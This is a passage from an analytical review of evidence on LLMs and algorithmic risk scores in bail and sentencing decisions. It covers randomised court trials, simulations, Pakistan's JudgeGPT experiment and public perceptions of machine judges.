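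Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested whether a defendant's occupational prestige affected the sentences given by two versions of ChatGPT 5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all from 2025. In one case, either a doctor or a receptionist embezzled money from patients. DeepSeek sentenced the doctor to about a year more than the receptionist. Claude gave no usable answers, and the other three models' sentences for the two defendants differed by at most about three months. Earlier experiments on people had found a gap of about eight months.

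A gap between the doctor's sentence and the receptionist's may not be a bias. Patients have to trust their doctor more than the receptionist, and many judges would openly give a longer sentence for abusing that trust. The test is based on the assumption that job title should not matter, but deciding whether it should is part of developing a theory of sentencing.

Liu also varied whether an expert who testified about the defendant's mental state came from Yale or Ohio State, and asked the models to rate the likelihood of a death sentence from 1 to 10. Ratings were 0.1 to 0.6 points higher with the Ohio State expert, compared with 1.5 points higher in research on people. The models' smaller gaps may not mean less bias, because each comes from about ten runs and the ratings ranged from 3 to 9. If ratings in each condition had a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages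 of ten would have a standard error of 2 × √(2/10), or about 0.9. A measured gap of 0.3 would then be compatible both with no bias and with a bias as large as people's. The range itself is more worrying, because a model that gives the same murderer a 3 on one run and a 9 on the next would be a poor adviser in a capital case. The range also fits badly with the reports of very consistent models, so consistency probably depends on the model and the kind of answer requested.

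### What an invented case leaves out

The defendants in these experiments are fictional, so a judge does not have to watch the defendant's face or wonder whether an appeal court will reverse her. With a real defendant, she might be more careful, or more afraid of looking lenient. The experiments may therefore predict how models behave in court better than they predict how judges do. A model that reads a case file receives text whether or not the defendant exists, so its answer in an experiment should resemble its answer in court, provided the text is similar.

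But real case files would often differ from these vignettes. An experimenter gives the judge and the machine a page or two of settled facts, while many sentencing hearings are about what the facts are. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis first had to decide whether to believe that he drove the car in a shooting, and that decision probably mattered more than the judge's views on the proper sentence for it. A real file would also include arguments by lawyers, who would soon learn what kind of writing sways a particular model.

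Invented cases have an advantage over court records because an experimenter can change a defendant's dialect and nothing else. Real defendants always differ in other ways too, so a gap between their sentences could have many causes. Invented cases are therefore good for finding influences that shouldn't be there. They are much worse for showing that a sentence is right, since the Haifa studies had to compare the models with judges, whose own sentences are in question.

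Most of these experiments also tested people and machines separately, whereas a court that adopted an LLM would probably show the model's proposal to a judge. If she would have chosen five years and the model proposes seven, we cannot predict from separate tests whether she will settle on five, six or seven. Green and Chen tested the two together, but their participants were online workers who had never sent anyone to jail.

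## Field studies of judges who receive risk scores

Experiments with online workers and invented defendants do not show what judges do with a risk score in a real case. Studies of working courts are better evidence, but two problems make their results hard to interpret.

### Missing outcomes and competing aims

If a judge releases 100 people and jails another 20, researchers can count her mistaken releases by checking who missed court, but they can't find out how many of the 20 would have come back. They call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's own decision determines which cases have an outcome to study.

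Estimating the missing outcomes from similar people is risky. A researcher could assume that the 20 jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same age and criminal record. But if the judge jailed them because they had threatened witnesses, and the data do not include threats, the estimate will be too low and her decisions will look needlessly harsh.

Judges also consider more than the risk of a new crime. A judge who releases a 19-year-old with a high risk score may agree with the forecast but think jail would do a teenager too much harm. A study that counts only new arrests will record the release as a mistake if the teenager is arrested again, even though the judge knowingly accepted that risk.

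### The trial in Dane County

The best way to address the first problem is to choose at random the cases in which judges see a score. Dane County, Wisconsin, did this with the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived. For even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them. Judges got no printout for odd-numbered cases. Only the clerk knew which numbers were coming, so prosecutors could not steer cases into either group.

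The judge chose between a signature bond, which releases someone on a signed promise to return, and cash bail. In every case she had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and lawyers sometimes told her about the defendant's job or family. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, using only each person's first hearing. Their counts give these rates:

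| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Bail of $1,000 or less | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Bail above $1,000 | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Missed court | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. There was some evidence that the PSA made judges more lenient with women at every risk level and stricter with high-risk men. But the sample included only 400 women, and Imai and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

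The printout influenced judges' decisions, even though bail rates were nearly identical with and without it. Staff worked out a recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it, so *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) could compare how often judges agreed with it in each group. Judges agreed with the recommendation 69.9% of the time when they had not seen it and 75.5% of the time when they had. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and the printout changed the result in roughly one case in 18.

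When the PSA recommended bail, showing it to the judge raised the share of defendants who got bail from 43% to 52%. When it recommended release, showing it lowered that share from 15% to 11%. Because these effects were in opposite directions, the overall bail rate barely changed. A court that knew only that its judges followed the tool in three-quarters of cases and overrode it in the rest could not tell whether the tool had influenced them.

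PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in which the risk score probably affected the decision. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in bail, and his lawyer asked for a second chance. The court official called it "a close call" and followed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which favoured release.

### Whether the changed decisions were better

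Judges may have followed the PSA more often without making fewer mistakes. To check, Ben-Michael and colleagues looked at two kinds of error: giving a signature bond to someone who then offended, and imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. Researchers cannot observe the second error directly, but the random assignment lets them measure how much its rate changed.

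Chance should put about the same share of harmless people in each group. A harmless person gets either a signature bond, which researchers can see was right, or needless bail. So if correct signature bonds rise by one percentage point, needless bail must fall by one point. It follows that

change in errors = change in signature bonds followed by an offence − change in signature bonds not followed by one.

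The data contain every term on the right-hand side. In Imai and colleagues' counts for new crime, signature bonds followed by an offence fell from 22.4% of all cases to 21.3%, and signature bonds with no later offence rose from 52.4% to 53.1%. Errors therefore fell by just under two percentage points. The margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points either way, so the drop could easily be chance, and a modest benefit or harm could have gone undetected. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' characteristics and found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crime or new violent crime.

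The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendation had been final, which they did not test in the trial. Only cases where the judge and the PSA disagree affect this comparison, because when they agree they make the same mistakes. In the group without printouts, judges gave signature bonds to 195 people for whom the PSA recommended bail, and set bail for 89 people for whom it recommended release. The researchers know what the 195 did afterwards, but not what the 89 would have done if judges had not set bail.

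If 10% of the 195 committed a new violent crime, the judges were right about roughly 156 more of these people than the PSA was. The judges were then right more often overall, even if the PSA was right about all of the other 89. If 30% of the 195 had some more common outcome, the difference would be only 78, and whether the judges or the PSA were right more often would depend on what the 89 would have done.

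Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judges did, especially on non-white defendants, without missing significantly fewer offenders. The evidence favoured the judges if needless bail was considered at least 0.35 times as bad as a missed violent crime, or at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. They tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence clearly favoured the PSA.

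This is good evidence against making Dane County's recommendations binding, but weaker evidence against the scores, because a county policy turned the scores into recommendations. That policy recommended bail for 36% of people, although only about 6% committed a new violent crime.

Judges do not do especially well by this measure either. They set bail in a quarter of cases, so they would have made far fewer errors about violent crime by giving everyone a signature bond. Imai and colleagues found that a signature bond was best for the vast majority of people unless an offence was considered much worse than needless bail. They suggest that judges may also be too severe, with or without the PSA.

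### A language model in the judge's place

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the cases to Llama 3, an open LLM that Meta released in 2024. They told it to act as a Dane County judge, described the risks of releasing a defendant and of jailing one unnecessarily, and gave it the facts that go into the PSA. They asked it to choose between cash bail and release and to explain its choice. Like the PSA, it chose cash bail unnecessarily far more often than the judges did, without missing significantly fewer offenders. Its overall error rate was also higher.

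The result does not show that LLMs in general are too harsh. Llama 3 is now an old model, and it did not have the police officer's account, the lawyers' arguments, or information about how rarely people offended in Dane County. The prompt asked whether each risk was "too high", which left the model to choose its own threshold. Different wording might have made it more lenient. A court would need to test for this before relying on such a model, because the model's fluent explanation would not reveal that its threshold was wrong.

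The researchers then looked for the cases in which judges would benefit from seeing the PSA. Their best rule was to show it only when the scores for missing court and new crime were fairly high and the violence flag was present. This reduced errors by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it. The PSA's small benefit came in the extreme cases, which many proposals would send to a person while leaving the ordinary ones to a machine.

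### Why better forecasts might not have helped

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), the final report on the trial, covers all 30 months and also found that the PSA changed decisions but not outcomes. The change in decisions was clearest among people with a new-arrest score of 5, the score of the 21-year-old accused of stealing a car. The share who got a signature bond was 58% without the PSA and 45% with it, and most of the difference was a shift to bail of $500 or less. But 28% of all defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed hearings, days in jail before trial and racial fairness did not change significantly.

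Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The scores may not have separated risky people from safe ones very well in Dane County, where the rate of missed hearings rose only modestly with the score. Bail may also have made little difference. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would offend or miss court under one bail decision but not under another.

If that is right, a perfect forecast could have changed the behavior of only about five in every hundred defendants, even if the judge always followed it. The trial's null result may show that the county was trying to improve a forecast when it needed something that worked better than bail, such as reminders or transport to court. The result is therefore not evidence that judges failed to use good advice.

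In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County staff would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020. The study's final report came out four years later. Ben Green argues that agencies should prove a tool helps before they adopt it. Under that rule, Dane County officials would have had to wait for the results, even though they already had the tool and people trained to use it.

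### The simulated judge in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues studied arrests made in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In their simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people while keeping crime at the same level. "Crime" here mainly means missing court, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk when setting bail.

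The algorithm was more complex than the PSA. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe it as gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

To get around the missing outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that judges differ in leniency but get their cases largely by chance. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100 who are similar on average. The algorithm takes the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose outcomes are known, and jails the ten it considers riskiest. That leaves 80 people released, as many as the strict judge released. If 14 of the strict judge's 80 miss court but only ten of the algorithm's 80 do, the algorithm has chosen better.

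The method can test only whether the algorithm is better at choosing *additional* people to jail, not what would happen if it released people whom even the lenient judge had jailed. The headline figures simulate a whole new system, so they depend on assumptions about those people.

Judges' competing aims also make it hard to assess their predictions. A New York judge who jailed a defendant to protect the defendant's wife would look bad at predicting missed court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues tested several other goals and still found gains from the algorithm's predictions, but they could test only goals that their data recorded.

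The economist Ashesh Rambachan (2024) asked instead which decisions no plausible set of goals could explain. Suppose 40% of the people a judge releases from one group miss court, and he jails half of a second group. Data from more lenient judges show that at most 15 of every 100 people in the second group would miss court. Even if all 15 were among the 50 he jailed, only 30% of those he jailed would have missed court. He is therefore jailing safer people while releasing riskier ones. Unless he has some reason other than risk to treat the groups differently, he must be misjudging the risk.

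Rambachan estimated that "at least 20%" of New York City judges made systematic mistakes of this kind, as Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports. This is a minimum, so the other judges may make them too, though the data cannot prove it. His results support using an algorithm where a judge is demonstrably wrong, which is a much narrower proposal than replacing every judge. A judge's choices may reflect bad forecasts or different values, and a simulation that scores only missed court dates will count both as errors.

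The New York and Dane County findings are therefore compatible. Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail constant and tested whether an algorithm could better choose whom to jail. Dane County's recommendations would also have changed how many people had to pay bail. The New York algorithm probably made better forecasts, since Kleinberg and colleagues trained it on local data, whereas the PSA's nine factors and fixed weights came from elsewhere. But no judge received the New York algorithm's advice, so the simulation doesn't show whether judges would have followed it, or in which cases.

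### The few judges who improved on the algorithm

A court that lets judges override a tool assumes they know when it is wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested this assumption in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using bail decisions from a large American city. The decisions date from October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% made decisions that were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm's.

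The study included 62 judges, so the successful group was only about six people. In a group that small, apparent skill could be luck, but Angelova and colleagues found suggestive differences in how these judges worked. The successful judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm did not have and were less likely to overreact to very striking events. For example, a good judge might act on news that a defendant had just entered drug treatment, while a worse one might set high bail for everyone for a month after a man she released killed someone.

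The average judge's overrides made decisions worse, which would normally justify forbidding overrides, but a ban would also stop the six judges who caught real mistakes. A court could instead record each judge's overrides, compare the results with what the algorithm would have achieved, and send doubtful cases to the judges with good records. This would apply the referral rule to individual judges rather than to judges as a class.

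Using a ranking to decide which judges may depart from the algorithm would be awkward. An elected judge is unlikely to accept a finding that her judgment is no better than random, and a defendant might reasonably object if his judge could not depart from the algorithm but another judge in the same court could. The ranking would also measure only the outcomes the court chose to count, so the judge who released the 19-year-old out of concern for his future would score badly.

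### Kentucky, Virginia and Pennsylvania

In 2011, Kentucky began to require its judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. Megan Stevenson reported in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released before trial rose only slightly. Missed court dates and new crimes rose slightly along with releases. Over time, the judges returned to their old habits.

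In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used the same reform to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a score. Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023). From then on they also received a recommendation, but only for people below a certain score. Lenient recommendations raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, although they gave judges no new information about risk.

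Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for mistakes. If the state's own tool recommends releasing a man, and he robs a shop after the judge releases him, she can point to the recommendation. The court in *Caldwell* had a similar concern about responsibility, that jurors might choose death too easily if they thought judges would take responsibility. In Kentucky, sharing responsibility had the opposite effect and made officials more lenient. Bail judges get most of the blame when they release someone, so sharing the blame makes release easier, which may explain the difference.

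But *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss 2023) cites research from Kentucky which found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the recommendations more often. As a result, racial disparities increased, even though the recommendations were made on the same terms for both races. A study of the tool alone would have missed this increase, because it came from the overrides.

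Virginia gave its judges risk scores at sentencing in the early 2000s to help them find low-risk offenders who did not need prison. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

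One reason was age. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, but the judges kept treating youth as a reason for leniency. Pruss notes that young defendants' sentences would have been longer if judges had followed the scores. The judges may have understood the risk but believed, as many people do, that an 18-year-old deserves less punishment than a 40-year-old for the same crime. A judge who ignores a forecast for that reason is doing her job, and her decision should not count as a failure of human review. But Virginia's judges also sentenced black defendants more harshly than other defendants with the same score, which is much harder to defend.

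In 2010, Pennsylvania's legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to create a risk tool, and judges started receiving its results in July 2020. Pruss interviewed 15 judges, who overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They called it "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". In an early analysis, the commission found that the tool had no effect on sentences.

What the judges received helps explain their indifference. After more than 100 mostly hostile public comments, the commission removed the most controversial parts of the tool, so judges no longer saw a score. If the tool classed a defendant as low or high risk, a small box showed "Additional Information", which was a suggestion to order a presentence report. Otherwise, it showed "NA". Counties already had different habits about ordering these reports, and many judges knew little about the tool. Even judges who strongly supported risk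 assessment criticised this version.

Only 17% of the judges Pruss contacted agreed to an interview, but they were probably more familiar with risk tools than the rest, so the others are unlikely to have used the tool much more. Her study is good evidence that a court can spend ten years on a tool that changes nothing. It is weaker evidence on whether judges would defer to a clear number, since they never got one. She also notes that the tool may have had drawbacks, including extra work for probation officers and longer waits in jail for defendants.

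### How much people defer to a wrong score

Critics of risk scores often predict that officials will simply do what the computer recommends. Testing this would require showing people wrong scores without telling them, which would be unethical in a real court, but Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did so by accident.

The county's child-welfare hotline gets calls about possible neglect or abuse, and workers decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 they began to see a score from 1 to 20, based on records of the family's contact with public services. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home was 18 or higher, a worker needed a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate. A technical fault made some records wrongly appear as zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*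 (2020).

The workers took the tool into account, since their decisions changed after it arrived. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. They probably noticed the errors because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records themselves. If a score suggested no history of trouble but the file contained three earlier investigations, a worker had good reason to distrust the score.

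Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study does not show how workers would respond to wildly wrong scores. It also does not show that the workers' own choices were best for the children, only that they resisted miscalculated scores. Still, if the county had let the tool decide alone, each miscalculated score would have directly determined a decision. The study is the clearest field evidence for a difficulty-based reason to keep a person involved, and that reason depends on the person having information that can expose the tool's mistake. A bail judge with six minutes and a score from a secret formula is much less able to detect one.

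De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations that other people had miscalculated. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too low for violent offences.

Judges in these studies rarely deferred blindly to risk scores, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's 2026 review likewise concludes that decision aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Selective deference is a more serious danger, as in Kentucky, where judges followed lenient advice for some people and disregarded it for others. Requiring only that a judge have the final word does not prevent this, and neither does a high override rate.

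Judges may not be as sceptical of LLMs as they have been of risk scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that much of the research showing excessive trust in machines comes from diagnosis, such as pilots reading cockpit warnings, while research showing excessive *distrust* comes mostly from forecasts of what people will do. A risk score is a forecast, and a judge may feel entitled to make her own prediction. An LLM's summary of a case file seems closer to a cockpit warning because it reports facts that are either right or wrong, and a busy judge may not check them.

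### A language model for Pakistan's trial judges

The first large trial of an LLM in working courts took place in Pakistan. The country has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its courts had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the judiciary to build JudgeGPT, an assistant that looks up Pakistani statutes and rulings before it answers. It does not score defendants, and judges still make every decision.

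The researchers randomly divided 1,559 trial judges, about half of the country's total, into three groups. One got JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work. Another got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third, the control group, took only the general course. Before the experiment, only about a quarter of the judges said they were familiar with LLMs.

Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who had access but took only the general course. They mostly asked it to explain legal concepts and help with drafting. Training also shifted their requests towards improving or summarising text and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is more likely and takes longer to spot. This change is sensible because a judge who wrote a paragraph can quickly tell whether the model has altered its meaning.

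Districts where more judges had both the tool and the training resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% above the average. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments rose slightly by the researchers' measures, even though they contained more text that appeared AI-generated. The judges did not report working longer hours. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved the courts about $38.50, or at least $10 on more cautious assumptions.

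The evidence on use is stronger than the evidence on output. Individual judges received the tool at random, but court records give case totals by district. The estimate of 1,848 cases comes from comparing 118 courts, a much smaller sample than 1,559 judges. Courts that happened to get more trained judges could also have differed in other ways, but Mehmood and colleagues checked for this and their main conclusions held.

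It is harder to tell whether the decisions were right. A fall in appeals could mean that judgments were better, but also that they were more persuasively written or that the losing side could not afford to continue. Researchers could test this by asking experienced judges to check a random sample of files for invented precedents, missed evidence and unjustified sentences, without telling them which of the original judges had used JudgeGPT.

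The benefit may still be large for someone waiting in jail. If a trial court with a long backlog resolves cases 6% faster, some innocent people go home sooner. JudgeGPT produced this speedup without recommending bail or a sentence, so a country could adopt such a tool and still leave the decision about each defendant to a judge. But the study did not measure how often judges who used JudgeGPT's summaries went back to the case file.

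## Whether people regard machine judgments as fair

A court that uses a machine to help clear its backlog still needs people to accept its decisions. Psychologists, notably Tom Tyler, have found that people obey the law partly because they think its procedures are fair. Litigants are also more likely to accept a ruling against them if they think the procedure was fair. They want to be able to speak and to be given reasons. They think better of a procedure that lets them speak, even when what they say has little influence on the result, because being heard acknowledges them as members of the community.

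People who think machine judgments are unfair may comply less, even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a judge. This is an unusual reason for having human judges, because it would no longer apply if people came to see machine judgments as fair, regardless of the machine's error rate or how much a defendant could lose.

Public opinion does not determine what is fair. If people feel better for having spoken even when nobody acts on what they said, a court could placate them with a hearing that has no effect on the outcome. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, accept that people may suffer from "false consciousness" and believe a robot judge is fair when it isn't. People could also reject a machine that would treat them better than their local judge does.

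### One unlucky man in three courts

In September 2020, Chen and colleagues gave 1,710 Americans a story about John Smith, a 25-year-old. There were three versions, and in each the decision goes against him. In one, an arbitrator refuses him a $2,500 refund for a camera that he says has a smudged lens. In another, a court denies him bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he waves a gun at a bank teller in poor health, who dies of a heart attack, and he gets fifteen years, the maximum for manslaughter.

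Each participant read one story, in which either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent, made the decision. John got a hearing in only some versions. The decision process also varied between one that anyone could trace through a flowchart and one too complex to describe simply. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair.

The algorithm's average rating was 0.47 points lower than the human's. In a second experiment, in March 2021, 5,086 people read only the bail story, and the gap was 0.58 points.

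That difference is modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, judging by the reported margins of error, which put the standard deviation of the ratings in the second experiment at nearly 1.8 points. If one participant were picked at random from each group, the one who had read about the human judge would give the higher rating only about 59% of the time, counting ties as half.

### Whether the gap grows with the stakes

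If people object to machine judges because of what a defendant can lose, the gap should be wider for a prison sentence than for a camera. The first experiment's regression gives these averages (the gaps can differ by 0.01 because of rounding):

| Story | What is at stake | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | $2,500 | 3.59 | 3.24 | 0.35 |
| Bail | time in jail before trial | 4.63 | 4.22 | 0.41 |
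| Sentence | ten years in prison | 4.97 | 4.42 | 0.56 |

The gap widens down the table, but the increase is small enough to be due to chance, and Chen and colleagues conclude that they have no evidence that the human advantage grows with the stakes. Their data support that conclusion, but the experiment was too small to show that stakes don't matter. Given the margin of error, the sentencing gap could be anywhere from 0.65 points wider than the refund gap to 0.25 points narrower. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 points would require roughly 11,000 people for those two stories alone, about ten times as many as read them.

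Even a clear increase would be hard to attribute to the stakes, because the stories also differ in the kind of judgment they require. The refund depends on an observable fact, bail on a forecast, and the sentence partly on blame. Someone who thinks only a person can condemn a criminal would object most to the third story even if John faced a week in prison. A better test would keep the crime and the evidence the same and vary only the penalty, from a $100 fine to ten years in prison. One study that Chen and colleagues cite, by Markus Langer and colleagues, examined how stakes affect acceptance of automation, but in job interviews.

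Surprisingly, the table also shows that people thought an algorithm that imposed a fifteen-year sentence was fairer than a human arbitrator who refused a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Participants may also have sympathised more with a disappointed customer than with an armed robber. If so, their ratings of the *procedure* partly reflect whether they thought John deserved to lose, which makes comparisons between the stories even less reliable.

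### What people think the machine lacks

In the bail experiment, Chen and colleagues also asked how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel that he had been able to make his case. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the fairness gap and beliefs about thoroughness 27%, compared with 12% for understanding and 2% for feeling heard.

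More than half of the gap therefore seems to come from difficulty-based reasons, which good evidence of a machine's performance could remove. But participants had already read that the algorithm could predict risk "to a very high degree of accuracy", in the same words used for the judge. Many evidently did not believe it, so a court is unlikely to persuade everyone just by announcing that its software is accurate.

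These percentages depend on the strong assumption that nothing except trust in legal authorities, which the researchers adjusted for, affects both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge may rate it low on every question, so that her doubts about its accuracy result from her objection rather than cause it. The experiment also does not measure how many people think only a person may punish, because denying bail is not supposed to be a punishment.

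### Hearings and explanations

In the bail experiment, a hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points, and a decision that people could trace raised them by 0.30. Together, these gains nearly equal the 0.58-point gap between human judges and algorithms, so participants rated an algorithm that offered both about as highly as a human judge who offered neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

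The comparison is uneven, though, because the same improvements also help the human judge. The average ratings with and without a hearing were:

| Who decides on bail | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| Algorithm | 4.08 | 4.30 |

If both hold hearings, people still rate the human as fairer by about 0.65 points. A machine can offset this gap only where it offers something that people currently go without. That may be possible for small claims that a busy official decides on paper, but much less so for felony sentencing, where the defendant already has a hearing before a judge. The most serious decisions tend to come with the most procedure, so a machine can add little to them.

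The type of explanation may matter. In *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, Henning and Langenbach (2024) studied decisions by public authorities and found that sufficiently individualised reasons helped automated decisions more than human ones, and largely closed the gap in perceived fairness between them. Chen and colleagues did not find that explanations helped automated decisions more, but they tested whether people could work out how each factor had affected the result, not whether the person affected received reasons written for them.

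A large language model can write reasons for every defendant at almost no cost, so courts could easily adopt this remedy. But those reasons may not be what produced the decision. Chen and colleagues themselves warn about "faux explanations" that are soothing but untrue. A prisoner who receives a courteous, detailed and false account of why he got six years may think the procedure was fair and so be less likely to appeal.

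### A human reviewer who barely looks

Courts are much more likely to give judges an algorithm's advice than to replace them with one. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested this arrangement in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, which reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. They evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. A University of Hong Kong seminar announcement with the same title (2026) adds that the human's review was either thorough or brief, both with and without an algorithm's recommendation.

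As before, people thought the algorithm was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer eliminated the gap, even when the reviewer gave the case minimal scrutiny.

The effect was complete among white participants and conservatives but only partial among black liberals. The experiments do not establish why, but black liberals may have less faith in the reviewer. Such distrust would have some basis, since Kentucky's judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for similar white ones. A finding about such a specific group needs to be replicated before anyone bases policy on it. Still, black Americans are more likely than white Americans to go to prison, so an average over the whole population can hide the doubts of people who are more likely to face the procedure.

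Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) found a similar overall result in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*. They told 264 participants who had supposedly made a legal decision, then asked them to evaluate it. Participants rated an AI judge as less fair than a human judge, both in how it reached the decision and in how it treated the person. They rated a human working with AI much like a human alone.

This supports the larger study, but not very strongly. If Demir and colleagues divided their participants equally into three groups, and the ratings varied as much as in the 2020 experiment, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. A study of that size could easily miss a difference between the mixed and human courts as large as the gap between human and algorithm in the 2020 experiment.

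### Human-washing

Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that people respond to the presence of a reviewer, not to how carefully she reviews. A court could therefore make a flawed algorithm seem acceptable by adding a person who hardly looks at its recommendations, a danger they call "human-washing."

If the public considers a quick glance at a bail score as fair as a proper check, a court that cares mainly about its reputation will choose the quick glance because it saves time. At 15 minutes each, checking 40 scores properly takes ten hours, while glancing at each for one minute takes 40 minutes.

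Public approval is therefore a poor test of oversight. If people are as likely to approve of a token review as of a thorough one, their approval is no evidence of which one the court has.

Ben Green proposes that the public or an elected body should approve an algorithm before an agency uses it. The problem is that voters who are satisfied by the mere presence of a reviewer may not look closely at the agency's evidence that the review works.

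It also weakens the argument that courts need human judges to keep public trust. People may regard a sentence as fair as long as a person appears to be in charge, and Isaac Taylor's Judge Joe, who always imposes the sentence his program recommends, might meet that condition. Someone who wants judges to do more than Joe does needs a different argument, such as that judges should be answerable for their sentences or that they might catch a mistake.

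Participants could reasonably think that even a quick review had some value, because the reviewer in the story could still reject the algorithm's advice. Allegheny County's child-welfare workers, for instance, did notice when a fault gave them wrong scores. A stricter experiment would tell people how many errors the reviewer had caught, or that she had never overridden the algorithm in a thousand cases. If they still considered her court as fair as one with a careful judge, human-washing would be an even more serious danger.

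### What federal judges say they do

The participants in these experiments knew what the algorithm had done because the story described it. To learn what algorithms do in real courts, one has to ask the judges. In December 2025, for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a questionnaire to 502 American federal judges chosen at random from 1,738, and 112 (22.3%) responded.

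About 62% of those who replied had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Only five of the 110 judges who answered a question about uses said AI helped inform their decisions, and two said they used it to *make* decisions.

Those two judges may have let a chatbot choose between two legal arguments, or they may have ticked the box for something trivial. Even if the 110 respondents were a perfect random sample, two positive answers would be consistent with there being anywhere from about four to about 110 such judges in the federal system.

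Nearly four in five of the selected judges did not respond, so the sample is imperfect. In an article from Northwestern University, *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, Linna calls a random sample a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges, subject to the limitations of any survey. But although the judges were selected at random, they chose whether to respond. If none of the 390 who did not respond had used the tools, the share of users among all 502 selected judges would be 14%, and if all of them had, it would be 91%. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who enjoy using AI may have been more willing to respond, while others may have been reluctant to admit using it.

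Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers. They said they did not use AI in their work, but had earlier reported using at least one of the tools, and three of these judges had reported weekly use. Jaitley and colleagues think this may be an oversight or reflect how rarely the judges use AI.

The survey listed chatbots and legal research products, not risk assessment tools such as the PSA, so it does not measure how many judges see risk scores. Of its 112 respondents, 31 were bankruptcy judges, who do not handle criminal sentencing.

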